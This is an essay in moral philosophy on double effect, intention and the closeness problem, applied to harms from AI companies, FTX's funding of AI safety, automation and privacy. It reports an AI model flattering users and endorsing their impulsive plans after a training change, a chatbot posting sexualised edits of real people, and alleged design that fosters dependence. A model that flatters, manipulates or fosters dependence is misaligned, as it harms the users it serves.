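The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why intention seems to matter even though, in his view, it usually doesn't. His half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to judge how somebody decided. Suppose I break a promise because breaking it pays better. Looking back, you might say I was wrong to treat my own profit as a good enough reason. But if I had asked you beforehand why I should keep the promise, you would have pointed to the promise, not to the greed I would show by breaking it.

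Scanlon thinks the bombers confuse us in the same way. The rules of war allow an attack that would otherwise be murder, provided that it has a military objective, the attackers take care to spare civilians, and the expected deaths are proportionate. A munitions plant is a military objective, but a civilian population is not, even if frightening it would shorten the war. Terror bombing therefore lacks a justification, no matter who does it or why. A raid on the plant that would also demoralise the country is permissible only if destroying the plant would be enough to justify it.

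Scanlon extends the account to rescue. A driver learns that a van has stalled while carrying medicine that a patient needs to survive. The driver could easily restart the van, but knows that five other people need the patient's organs. The driver still has to help. Scanlon argues that people have a special authority over their own bodies, so the usefulness of the patient's organs does not create an exception to the duty to rescue.

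This theory would help an AI company less than the company might expect. Scanlon tentatively suggests that the benefits others get from someone's being killed or injured cannot justify an exception to the rule against harming, at least without that person's consent. He allows for self-defence and admits that some trolley cases are a problem for this view. Under a constraint like this, the company would still have to say whether it benefits from its users' injuries, though not what anyone intended.

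Scanlon also accepts that intentions can matter in a derivative way. Suppose I tell a friend about my plans to run for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post, or I confide my troubles to a man who plans to turn them into a comic novel. They wrong me by letting me continue on a false assumption. Similarly, if a chatbot company invited users to describe their darkest moments to help improve its crisis advice, while planning to sell advertising based on the answers, its intention would matter because users would have kept quiet if they had known.

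Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, develops the case against double effect at greater length. He gives the example of a woman who saves a man she hates, only because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on a campaign. Scanlon argues that permissibility concerns the options someone can choose between, and people cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers that the doctrine never required her to act for the best reason. It forbids only acting for wrongful reasons, and wanting a rival to have less money is not wrongful. He adds that a man who is indifferent to a drowning stranger cannot choose to care either, yet he still has to save her.

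McMahan's other argument is against Frances Kamm, who holds that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, because his bad intention gives them no objection based on how the act affects them. McMahan describes a man whom an enemy is about to murder. A bystander could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of her bones, so she is not required to. She is willing to accept the broken bones, but she wants his organs for other patients, so she shoots him before the enemy can damage them. He is no worse off than if she had walked away, but he seems to have a right that she not kill him. McMahan asks why, if the difference between killing and letting die can matter without leaving the victim worse off, the difference between intending and foreseeing can't matter too.

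That is a fair challenge to Kamm, but it doesn't show that intention matters. Killing the man is something the bystander does to him, and we could see that she had done it even if we didn't know why.

### McIntyre and Davis on what does the work

Another criticism, from the philosophers Alison McIntyre and Nancy Davis, is that double effect adds nothing once the other reasons are properly stated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such critics find the proportionality condition too vague because it requires only a sufficient reason to cause the harm. Once we spell out the more specific principles that determine what counts as sufficient in a particular field, those principles seem to provide all the justification.

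People often use double effect to defend giving a dying patient opioids that might shorten life. But the defence works only if the patient is terminally ill and urgently needs relief, and the patient or a proxy agrees to the treatment. None of the four traditional conditions requires consent, and consent is not a matter of weighing benefits against harms. (The example also assumes that the drugs commonly hasten death, which specialists in palliative care deny.) Similarly, the laws of war require attackers to give civilians effective warning when circumstances permit, and each side to move civilians under its control away from military targets where feasible. Philosophers rarely mention either duty when they discuss the tactical bomber.

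The encyclopedia suggests a historical explanation for why the doctrine looks like a single principle. If a tradition begins with an absolute ban on causing anyone's death, it needs exceptions for self-defence, dangerous surgery and war. Its followers can describe every exception as an unintended death if they narrow the ban to causing death intentionally, though the exceptions may have little else in common.

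This criticism makes a persuasive case that the doctrine leaves out a great deal. Even if a company showed that its users' injuries were side effects, it would still have to say whether it warned those users, how it tested the product and how it responded to the first complaints. But McIntyre and Davis's argument is weaker against the means principle, because "Do not use people without their consent" is itself a specific principle, and a list of the substantive reasons would probably have to include something like it.

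### Two executives and a third

Suppose a company needs two signatures to release a chatbot. Ana and Ben have both read a report predicting that two million people will use it and that long conversations with it will seriously harm about 200 of them. Whoever signs, a binding contract sends a fifth of the income to an independent safety institute. Ana signs because she wants the institute to have the money. Ben signs because he wants his bonus, and he would not mind if the institute closed. Can it be permissible for Ana to sign but not for Ben?

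Thomson and Scanlon would say no, since the 200 people and the institute fare the same either way. Even a defender of double effect can agree, because neither executive wants anyone harmed and neither plan depends on harming anyone. McMahan would not call Ben's reason wrongful merely because it is selfish, since he thinks people may refrain from theft just to stay out of prison.

Only the proportionality condition could distinguish Ana from Ben. Mangan required a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. If that reason is the good the agent aims at, Ben has only his bonus, which cannot justify 200 serious injuries. If it is the good the release will actually do, Ana and Ben are equally justified or unjustified. The second reading is better, because on the first the company could make the same release permissible by giving Ben's job to somebody with better aims, even though the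 200 users would gain nothing.

Without the contract, their aims would matter more, because Ben might spend the institute's share on marketing. But then the release would have different results depending on who was in charge, and a sceptic can say those results are what matter.

In a harder case, a third executive, Carla, approves the release because she expects some lonely users to become dependent on the chatbot and pay for the premium plan. The product and the injuries are the same as before, but Carla intends a harm as a means. Double effect forbids her to sign, even if it permits Ana to. Scanlon would instead ask whether the release is justified without counting the money that comes from dependence. If it is, Carla may sign, though her reasoning is disgraceful.

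Defenders can reply that they are judging Carla's plan, not her feelings, which may include fondness for lonely people. If engineers found a free way to prevent the dependence, Ana would install it and Carla would try to stop them, just as Foot's judge would look for another way to kill the innocent man. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that critics have long misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine, and that a version that distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it escapes their objection. In *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, Frugé (2019) goes further and bases permissibility on the intentions an agent could have had, not the actual ones. On such a view, the release might be permissible for Carla too, because she could have acted on Ana's plan.

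The reply about plans gives outsiders a good reason to read internal emails and sales targets, which help to predict what a company will do when a fix becomes available. It doesn't show that Carla acted impermissibly when she signed. Blocking the fix would be a separate act, and it would be wrong for Ana too. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about the release itself, though Carla is still the wrong person to put in charge of the product.

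### When people call a harm intentional

Psychologists have found a different reason for caution about intention. In Knobe (2003), *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

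The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, but 82 per cent of the first group said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the second said he helped it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

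Other researchers have since found the same pattern with different stories, languages and populations, as Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler recount in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* Some philosophers suspected that participants called the harm intentional only because they had no other way to condemn the chairman. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm this in 2021, when people tended to agree with their statement that he did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserved blame. Sytsma and colleagues then asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed the chairman. Of those two, about 66 per cent of people preferred the one that called the harm intentional to the one that denied it was. So the pattern is probably more than a way of expressing blame.

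If disapproval affects what people call intentional, double effect could become circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people may be inclined to call this death intended, but not the same death when the trolley is diverted to save five people. In both cases, the death does nothing to protect whatever is on the other track. Critics of AI companies could make the same mistake by calling an injury intended because the company was greedy, and then condemning the company because the injury was intended. Asking a chatbot for a neutral opinion would not help either. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little of this bias in language models before fine-tuning (later training that makes them more useful), and a stronger bias afterwards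 in every model it tested.

The experiments are less of a problem for the removal test. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", a word that, as Scanlon notes, can mean merely that someone knew what he was doing. Knobe did not ask whether the programme would have made as much money if the environment had not been harmed. It plainly would have, and even people who are furious with the chairman can see that.

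Recent research on AI companies has measured blame more than intention. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to judge a developer whose AI system hacks bank accounts. In one story, the developer had found in tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and a user then ordered the theft. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money. Participants judged the developer about equally responsible for causing the harm, and about equally blameworthy, in both stories.

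In the first story, participants thought the developer was best placed to foresee the theft but blamed the user significantly more. That fits the idea that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. But the user had also given the order, so the experiment cannot show that intention explains the extra blame. People may also want a company to pay without deciding that it intended anything. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

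### What agreement about trolleys can show

Defenders of double effect can point to a much larger body of evidence. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study of how people in 42 countries judge three trolley cases. Besides the switch and the push, they used Thomson's loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless it hits the one man on the loop and stops. In every country, people found the switch most acceptable, the loop less so and the push least, although willingness to sacrifice the one varied a good deal between countries.

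A shared ranking across so many countries is strong evidence that the difference between the switch and the push is not a local custom or a philosopher's invention. But it does not show which principle people are following. The death is a means in both the loop and the push, so people who cared only about that should have treated the two alike. They may also object to physical force, or to moving somebody who was standing safely out of the way. Philosophers disagree about the loop too. Thomson thought an extra bit of track could not make much moral difference. McMahan imagines a bystander who has diverted the trolley onto the loop and then finds that she could free the man. He sees little difference between pushing the man and leaving him there because she needs his body.

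Agreement does not prove that a judgement is correct, either. Knobe's result also appears in several languages, yet a defender of double effect would hardly accept it as proof that bad side effects are intended. Brand-Ballard, in his review *Intricate Ethics*, asks us to imagine a world where people could profit every day by letting a stranger drown but hardly ever by killing anyone. He doubts that people there would still think killing harder to justify than letting die. Our own intuitions may likewise be rules that work well in ordinary life but give wrong answers in strange cases. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites psychological research only as evidence that the doctrine appeals to many people, which is about as much as surveys can establish. Surveys do shift some of the burden onto sceptics, who need to explain why so many people see a difference between the switch and the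 push.

### Walen's toolkit

One way to keep that difference without relying on intention is to look at the claims people have against one another. Walen (2014), in *Transcending the Means Principle*, begins, like Quong, by imagining that the victim is absent. If the man on the side track claims a right not to be hit, his claim leaves the five worse off than if he had been absent. If a man on a bridge claims a right not to be pushed, his claim leaves them no worse off, since without him they would have died anyway. Walen calls the first kind of claim restricting and argues for the restricting claims principle, which holds that such claims should be considerably weaker than the second kind.

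Walen later replaced the test of absence with the idea of a toolkit, the things an agent is entitled to use. As he explains in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology* (2021), the switch belongs to the trolley company, but the five people's need puts it in the bystander's toolkit because borrowing it burdens the company little. Once she may use it, the man on the side track has only a restricting claim, which five claims to be saved can outweigh. The man on the bridge owns his body. Need alone might put it in her toolkit if using it would burden him little and benefit others greatly, but it cannot do so if using it would kill him.

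A data centre that pollutes the air is like the trolley on the side track. The company runs its own turbines and needs nothing from the neighbours, so the neighbours have restricting claims, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. By contrast, a company that trains a filter on people's conversations has to put something of theirs in its toolkit. Walen's theory would probably allow this without consent if the conversations were trivial and the filter saved lives, which is more permissive than Kleingeld's test. It would not allow the company to make an unwilling worker read material that left her seriously ill. A worker who genuinely consents has waived her claim.

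Walen can also solve the puzzle about Barry's wrench, which the bystander needs to divert the trolley towards Barry. He asks whether the harm is tightly connected to the use of the property. If the trolley could have hit somebody else instead, borrowing the wrench does its owner only a small wrong, and his death counts as a separate, restricting claim. But if a man owns a drug he needs to stay alive, taking it kills him, so his claim to it is as strong as his claim not to be killed. An illustrator who loses clients to an image generator is like Barry, because she would have lost them even if its makers had left her pictures out. A nurse whose conversation exposes her to embarrassment is more like the owner of the drug, though she has much less at stake.

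S. Matthew Liao and Christian Barry object that the principle merely restates the means principle. Walen answers that it explains why using people is especially hard to justify, since nobody could live an autonomous life if other people were always entitled to use their body and belongings when in need. Liao and Barry also raise the case of a bystander who turns the trolley only because she hates the man on the other track. Walen still denies that this makes her a murderer, but says that she commits a separate and lesser wrong by acting on a disrespectful reason. This answer is sensible for Carla too, because it explains why she seems worse than Ana without making users' rights depend on what she was thinking.

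### Kamm's productive purity

Frances Kamm also wants to do without intention, and in *Intricate ethics* she writes of "revising and even jettisoning" the importance of the distinction between intending and foreseeing for permissible conduct. Under her doctrine of productive purity, permissibility depends on the causal route from the act to the harm. Roughly, a greater good can justify a harm that the good itself brings about, but not a harm that must happen first to produce the good. When the bystander turns the trolley, moving it away from the five is already part of saving them, and the same movement kills the one. When someone pushes a man off a bridge, his death or injury comes first and the rescue follows from it.

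The doctrine has a second, stricter part. It must be possible for the harm to result from the greater good itself, or from something that amounts to that good, and not just from a step toward it, though indirect side effects may be an exception. Suppose a trolley is heading for a tool that somebody needs to save many lives. According to Brand-Ballard, Kamm therefore thinks it would be wrong to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, because doing so saves only the tool, and the people are saved later. She thinks diverting it would be permissible if the many people themselves were on the first track.

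Revenue is like that tool. When a company funds research that may save other people by selling a chatbot that injures some users, the sale is only a step towards the good, so the injuries fail the test unless they count as indirect. Double effect classes the same injuries as side effects. A safeguard does better under Kamm's doctrine. If a chatbot refuses to give out a dangerous recipe, the refusal itself protects the public, though it also frustrates a chemist with a legitimate question.

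Kamm and Walen would therefore treat the injured chatbot user differently. For Walen, the user has only a restricting claim, as long as the company needs nothing of hers that she has not freely given. Kamm would be suspicious of the justification even though nobody has used her. Kamm's view may be too strict, since few people would forbid a hospital to pay for operations with the income from its car park, even though the hospital knows that a driver there may eventually hit a pedestrian. Brand-Ballard also notes that Kamm's distinctions can be very fine. Kamm thinks a tactical bomber may destroy a factory if the vibrations bring down the roof of a nearby school and kill children, but not if flying pieces of the bomb kill them. Brand-Ballard doubts that other people share all these intuitions, and a principle that depends on them is a weak basis for condemning an industry.

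### Moral bars on working for AI companies

People concerned about AI safety have been arguing about whether a rule of this kind forbids them to support AI companies at all. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten) describes two groups who each worry that the other is breaking a deontological bar, a firm rule that people may not break even to achieve good results. One group wants to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to build superintelligence. The other wants to pause or ban the research, and some of its members think it looks like endorsing evil to help a company with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe because its rival's chance is 90 per cent. Alexander mentions an online poll that asked whether people would work as a concentration camp guard if they could get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as their colleagues.

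Alexander's best attempt at a general test forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that enemies would take advantage of anyone who kept to it. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, although the world would be better off if no country had one. Alexander should not exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, even though other bloggers mislead their readers, because their dishonesty doesn't doom him to lose. He thinks so many people already work for AI companies and invest in them that no norm against supporting them remains. He concludes that neither group is currently violating its bar.

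He notices that this reasoning would also permit someone to take the guard's job. This serious problem arises because his test depends on what other people are doing and not on what the guard does to the prisoners. The prisoners have a claim not to be beaten, however many other guards are willing to beat them. An employee at an AI company may have a better defence than the guard, but it has to come from what her work does to people and what they have agreed to, not from the size of the industry.

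One response to Alexander is that such bars must depend on what the person believes. Working for an AI company seems objectionable only on the assumption that the company may well cause extreme harm, so the bar would apply only to employees who accept that assumption. Critics who think an employee underestimates the danger should tell her so, rather than accuse her of breaking a rule that would apply to her only if she shared their beliefs.

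This gives belief the role that double effect gives to intention, although the two are different. An employee can believe that her company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without intending one. In another of Thomson's cases, Alfred gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. McMahan says there is no single answer to whether he may do so, because "permissible" can refer to what the agent believes, the available evidence or the facts.

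The evidence is the best guide for someone deciding whether to take a job. She doesn't know all the facts, and if only her beliefs counted, she could make the job permissible by not reading the company's risk report. That would be as odd as the pilot's looking inward. Two applicants with the same report should be subject to the same prohibition, even if one dismisses the report. If the report and everything else she could reasonably find out suggest that the company is making a catastrophe less likely, she violates no prohibition by joining, and critics who disagree will have to show what she has missed.

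## When the harm is almost the same thing as what is useful

Anyone who thinks intentions matter still has to say which effects of an act the agent intends. Philippa Foot raised this difficulty with an example in which a fat man leading a party of cavers out of a cave gets stuck in the exit. Flood water is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blast him out and then say his death was only a side effect, because they wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot believed that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would find it hard to say where the line between intended effects and side effects falls. Fischer and colleagues open their paper on the subject with a line from the Talmud saying that nobody can cut off a chicken's head and disown its death.

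Philosophers call this the closeness problem. The removal test doesn't solve it, because the cavers would still escape if the man somehow survived the blast. Bennett's terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead, could make the same kind of excuse. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a more brazen example, in which a man agrees to shoot the first mammal he sees in a zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The man argues that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human being. If such excuses work, almost anyone can describe a plan narrowly enough to leave out the harm.

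### Causing a death and constituting one

Part of the bomber's excuse is easy to answer by asking, as FitzPatrick (2006) does in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, how he means to make the civilians seem dead. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* points out that he kills them instead of using holograms or mind-altering drugs. Killing them is therefore a step in his plan toward making them seem dead. He might be just as pleased if by some miracle the bombs only knocked everyone out, but that shows only that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake. The removal test can mislead in the same way, by clearing an agent who has chosen the harm as the way to get what he needs.

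The bomber can refine his excuse by saying that he needs the bombs to hit the civilians hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths merely follow. He is then in the same position as the cavers, who don't need the man's death in order to blow him up. A solution has to explain why the blast and the death are too close for anyone to intend only the blast.

One proposal, based on causal nearness, counts a harm as intended if the chosen means makes it inevitable. Bennett considered and rejected this. So did Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who surveyed the proposed solutions in 2015. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, an essay in a student journal, explains their objection. A tactical bomber's raid can make the deaths of people near the factory inevitable, as removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb does the death of the fetus. Defenders of double effect want to call these deaths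 side effects, but the proposal would count them as intended. Requiring that the means logically entail the harm is too narrow a test, as FitzPatrick notes, because it is logically possible to survive a crushed skull.

FitzPatrick's own solution depends on whether the means causes the harm or constitutes it. Turning a trolley causes a death further down the line, which is a separate event. When the cavers blow the man to bits, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed, so the killing is not a separate event. FitzPatrick compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which nobody can do without aiming at the target. An agent who intends a means, knowing that it naturally constitutes a harm, intends the harm too.

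FitzPatrick adds several refinements that matter for the AI cases. Suppose a woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death the next day. She intends the cut, but she may merely foresee the death, because it is a later event. By contrast, FitzPatrick holds that a bomber who obliterates a whole district to kill one militant intends to kill the residents too. Their deaths are of no use to him, but destroying the district constitutes killing them.

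Some cases of constitution depend on rules that other people have made. If a university denies financial aid to students who fail any course, a lecturer who fails a student there knowingly makes that student ineligible. FitzPatrick thinks the lecturer may still regard the ineligibility as a side effect, because the university made the rule and the lecturer would prevent the result if he could. No similar argument works in the dynamite case, because the harm there doesn't depend on anyone's rule.

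### Objections to FitzPatrick

Nelkin and Rickless complain that FitzPatrick offers no definition of constitution for classifying new cases. He deliberately gave none, arguing that we can tell day from night despite dusk. That is a fair reply for the cave case, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to apply the theory to software, because he also concedes that the account would fail if all the cases we cared about fell into grey areas.

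Their other objection is to the idea that double effect forbids aiming at evil. If "evil" means something wrong, then an act is wrong because the agent aims at a wrong, which is circular. If it means something bad for somebody, then aiming at it is often fine, as when a surgeon amputates a leg. A defender of the secular version can avoid part of this dilemma by claiming only that intended harms need a stronger justification. But she still has to explain why they need one, and a better account of closeness won't help her do that.

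Some defenders accept the narrow description of what people intend. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, holds that an agent intends only the end and the steps the plan requires, even if other effects are causally inseparable from those steps. On this view, the soldier on the grenade intends only to absorb the shrapnel. Presumably the cavers could likewise say they intend only to clear the exit. Moschella does not think this makes every such act permissible, because people also have a duty of fairness, which forbids them to favour one person's good arbitrarily over another's. That moves most of the argument about the cave from intention to fairness. McMahan discusses a similar view of intention, on which someone can fire a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range while intending only to incapacitate him.

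Quinn tried to avoid the problem with his idea of direct agency. FitzPatrick replies with the example of a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city, knowing that the enemy government believes it is full. At the last minute the inhabitants return, and he bombs it anyway. He has no use for their presence, so on Quinn's account this is indirect agency, like the tactical bomber's. FitzPatrick thinks this bomber belongs with the terror bombers, and that only some idea of closeness can classify him that way.

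The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of this problem has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* concludes that the strongest version of the objection is still unanswered. FitzPatrick's distinction is still the most useful one for present AI harms, provided that the doubtful cases stay marked as doubtful. Neither he nor his critics discuss AI companies, so the applications below go beyond what they wrote.

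### FTX and its customers' deposits

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The court found that he had told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Customers lost about $8 billion.

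Some FTX money went to AI safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that $500 million went to Anthropic, and that the Future Fund, which FTX executives launched, earmarked $30 million for AI safety and gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an FTX grant recipient mentions another $5 million for the AI organisation Ought and money for many independent safety researchers.

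The accounting expert Peter Easton told prosecutors at the trial that the money for Anthropic and several other investments "must have come from customer funds", according to DL News. He gave similar evidence about charitable donations and property, saying that customers had supplied most of the money in almost every case. In the court filing *Limited Objection*, Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024) argued on behalf of FTX customers that the stake in Anthropic rightfully belonged to those customers. They cited Bankman-Fried's testimony that $500 million of customers' deposits had paid for it.

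The harm here is a means. The dollars FTX sent to Anthropic were dollars its customers no longer had, and the plan could not have worked if every deposit had been left untouched. FitzPatrick's distinction gives the same answer, because spending a customer's deposit is itself depriving her of it, not a cause of some later loss.

Bankman-Fried could try a version of Bennett's excuse and say that he needed to use the customers' money but didn't need them to end up short. He claimed on appeal that he could have repaid them in full, and Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the court did not think this mattered. The excuse separates the final shortfall from the taking of the deposits. The shortfall came later, when FTX collapsed, and he may have hoped to avoid it. But he had already taken the deposits without permission, and although repayment would have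 compensated the customers for that, he would still have used them.

A jury has decided what Bankman-Fried did with the deposits, so this conclusion does not depend on any open question about the company's plans. How far safety was his aim is less certain. The Anthropic payment and the earmarked grants come to about $530 million, less than 7 per cent of what customers lost, and the Anthropic stake was also an investment. The conclusion is also about his intentions. A researcher who accepted a grant without knowing where it came from did not intend to take anyone's deposit.

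### Grok and the paid picture

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user would reply to a woman's picture asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

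If a company spent the income from such subscriptions on safety research, whether it was using the harm as a means would depend on what it sold and to whom.

A man who pays for a sexualised picture of a colleague may say that he wants only the picture and would prefer her never to find out. Her distress if she found it would come later, and he may not intend it, though a harasser who wants her to see the picture does. But she has a complaint even before she finds it, because he has had a sexual image of her made without her agreement. Making the image and sexualising her are no more separate than the cavers' blast and the man's death.

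The company's position is harder to judge, because it needs only his subscription. If nearly all its subscribers want help with essays and a few abuse the image tool, the company is much like one that sells a chatbot to a fraudster. If it charges for the tool because it knows that many people will pay for pictures like this, it is selling the pictures, and it can't intend to sell them without intending that they exist. X, however, said it restricted the tool to subscribers because payment made it easier to hold abusers accountable. Whether double effect condemns xAI therefore depends on disputed facts, including how many people subscribed for this purpose and what its managers expected when they kept the tool available to subscribers.

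The company might also say that users were responsible for the pictures. FitzPatrick's lecturer can distance himself from the loss of financial aid partly because he would prevent it if he could. X could prevent many of the pictures, and its announcement a few days later described how it would. The delay counts heavily against the company under the minimisation condition, though it does not prove that anyone intended the harm.

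Theories of harmful use leave less room for dispute. The customer cannot have a picture of his colleague without using her photograph. Jonathan Quong's version of the means principle ignores intentions. Under it, the company that makes the picture also uses her photograph, provided that she has a rightful claim over what others do with her likeness, and she plainly seems to have a claim against this use.

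### Subscribers who cannot stop

A chatbot company may also profit when customers become dependent on its product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead.

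According to OpenAI, the company wanted users' approval and flattery happened to earn it, but nobody chose flattery as a means of getting approval. On FitzPatrick's view, a harm counts as intended only if the agent knows how it is related to the means, so his view gives no reason to call this harm intended. The complaint would be that OpenAI was careless about the testers' warning. A company that discovered the flattery, saw that flattered customers were renewing and kept the update for that reason would be much harder to defend.

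In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, and some users protested as though they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers, and it kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Attachment to the model evidently had some commercial value. But the episode is hard to interpret, because people get attached to novels and football clubs without coming to harm, and restoring a product that customers miss can be kind.

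Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and talks to a chatbot for five hours every night because he can no longer face an evening without it. If the company charges only a flat fee, the extra hours bring in no revenue and use computing power it has to pay for. The company needs him to renew. If it also sells advertising, the hours themselves are useful, since a longer conversation leaves room for more adverts.

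The company can then borrow Bennett's excuse and say it only needs the subscriber to come back every month as a dependent person would, not to be dependent. It would be equally happy if he came back because he enjoyed himself. The right reply is to ask, as FitzPatrick asks the bomber, how the company gets him to come back. If its designers made the chatbot difficult to leave by having it plead with him whenever he said goodnight, his dependence is a step in their plan, even though enjoyment would have served them as well. If they made it as helpful as they could and he became dependent anyway, the dependence brings in money they may never have counted on.

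Only evidence of what the company planned can show which description is right, and that evidence is disputed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Eight state attorneys general announced suits in October 2026. The documents that emerge from those suits may reveal more about intent than the outcome does, because a court can often hold a company liable for a defective product or a missing warning without deciding what anyone there intended.

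Many of the lawsuits concern deaths, where closeness favours the company. Even if designers set out to make a user dependent, his suicide months later is a distinct event that earns the company nothing. It resembles the death of the attacker who bleeds for a day after the cut. The company would have intended the dependence and, at most, foreseen the death, but that would be a poor defence. The woman with the knife was stopping an attack, whereas the user threatened no one, and a company that deliberately makes vulnerable people dependent can hardly claim to be surprised by what follows. Quinn would not need to separate the two harms, since the company would have deliberately involved the user in what hurt him.

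### Software that replaces staff

Some companies sell AI explicitly as a replacement for workers. In 2024 Artisan, a start-up that makes AI sales agents, put up billboards in San Francisco telling businesses to stop hiring humans.

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each. It buys software for $1 million a year and dismisses 70 of the staff. It saves $2.8 million a year in wages, or $1.8 million after paying for the software. The $2.8 million is the same money that its former staff no longer earn. The employer could not save it without the workers losing it, so the employer seems to intend their loss as a means.

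That conclusion is right about the wages but does not extend to everything the workers suffer. The call centre would save just as much if all 70 found better jobs the next morning. Months of unemployment, a missed mortgage payment or a bout of depression would come later and help nobody, so they are side effects. They are usually worse than the loss of a particular pay cheque.

It is also unclear whether ending somebody's wages counts as the kind of harm that double effect restricts. A customer who stops buying flowers from a florist intends not to pay her, yet few people would compare him to a terror bomber. Workers have stronger claims than florists, often including notice and redundancy pay, and an employer who breaks those promises wrongs them. But if the employer keeps its promises, the money it saves did not yet belong to the workers, whereas FTX took money its customers already owned.

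The software company is one step further from the job losses than the call centre. It needs people to lose their jobs if it charges a percentage of the wages its customers save, but not if it could get the same fee from a call centre that kept all 100 people and answered calls faster. A slogan about not hiring humans is some evidence that the company is relying on job losses, though it may just be a way to get attention. Contracts and sales targets would be better evidence, and the moral judgment of the company depends on what they show.

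The means principle gives a different result from double effect here. The 70 workers are like the man stuck in the cave in one respect, because the plan treats them as something to clear away. The call centre would have bought the software even if it had opened that morning with no staff, so nobody is using the workers, although the employer saves their wages. If the seller had trained the software on recordings of the workers' calls without their agreement, the workers would have a further complaint, and a stronger one under the means principle, because their own work would have helped to build their replacement.

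This is the hardest of the four cases. An intended loss can be less objectionable than an unintended one, and the workers' best argument may have nothing to do with intention. They can argue that it is unfair for society to let a few companies keep the gains from automation while the people it displaces bear the losses.

### Is the recording itself the loss of privacy?

The loss of privacy raises the closeness problem even when nobody disputes what a company planned. Suppose a company that sells a home voice assistant keeps a recording of a couple's argument, without their agreement, to train a safeguard that recognises when somebody is in danger. The company intends to record them, but does it also intend their loss of privacy?

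On one view, people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. A recording that sits unheard on a server puts the couple's privacy at risk, but they lose it only if a reviewer listens or a thief publishes the file. Under strict double effect, that loss is a side effect, because it results from the recording and the recording would be just as useful to the safeguard without it.

On another view, privacy is control over who has access to one's life. The couple lost that control when the company made a copy they did not know about and could not delete. The recording itself constitutes the loss, so FitzPatrick's account implies that a company that knows this intends both the recording and the loss.

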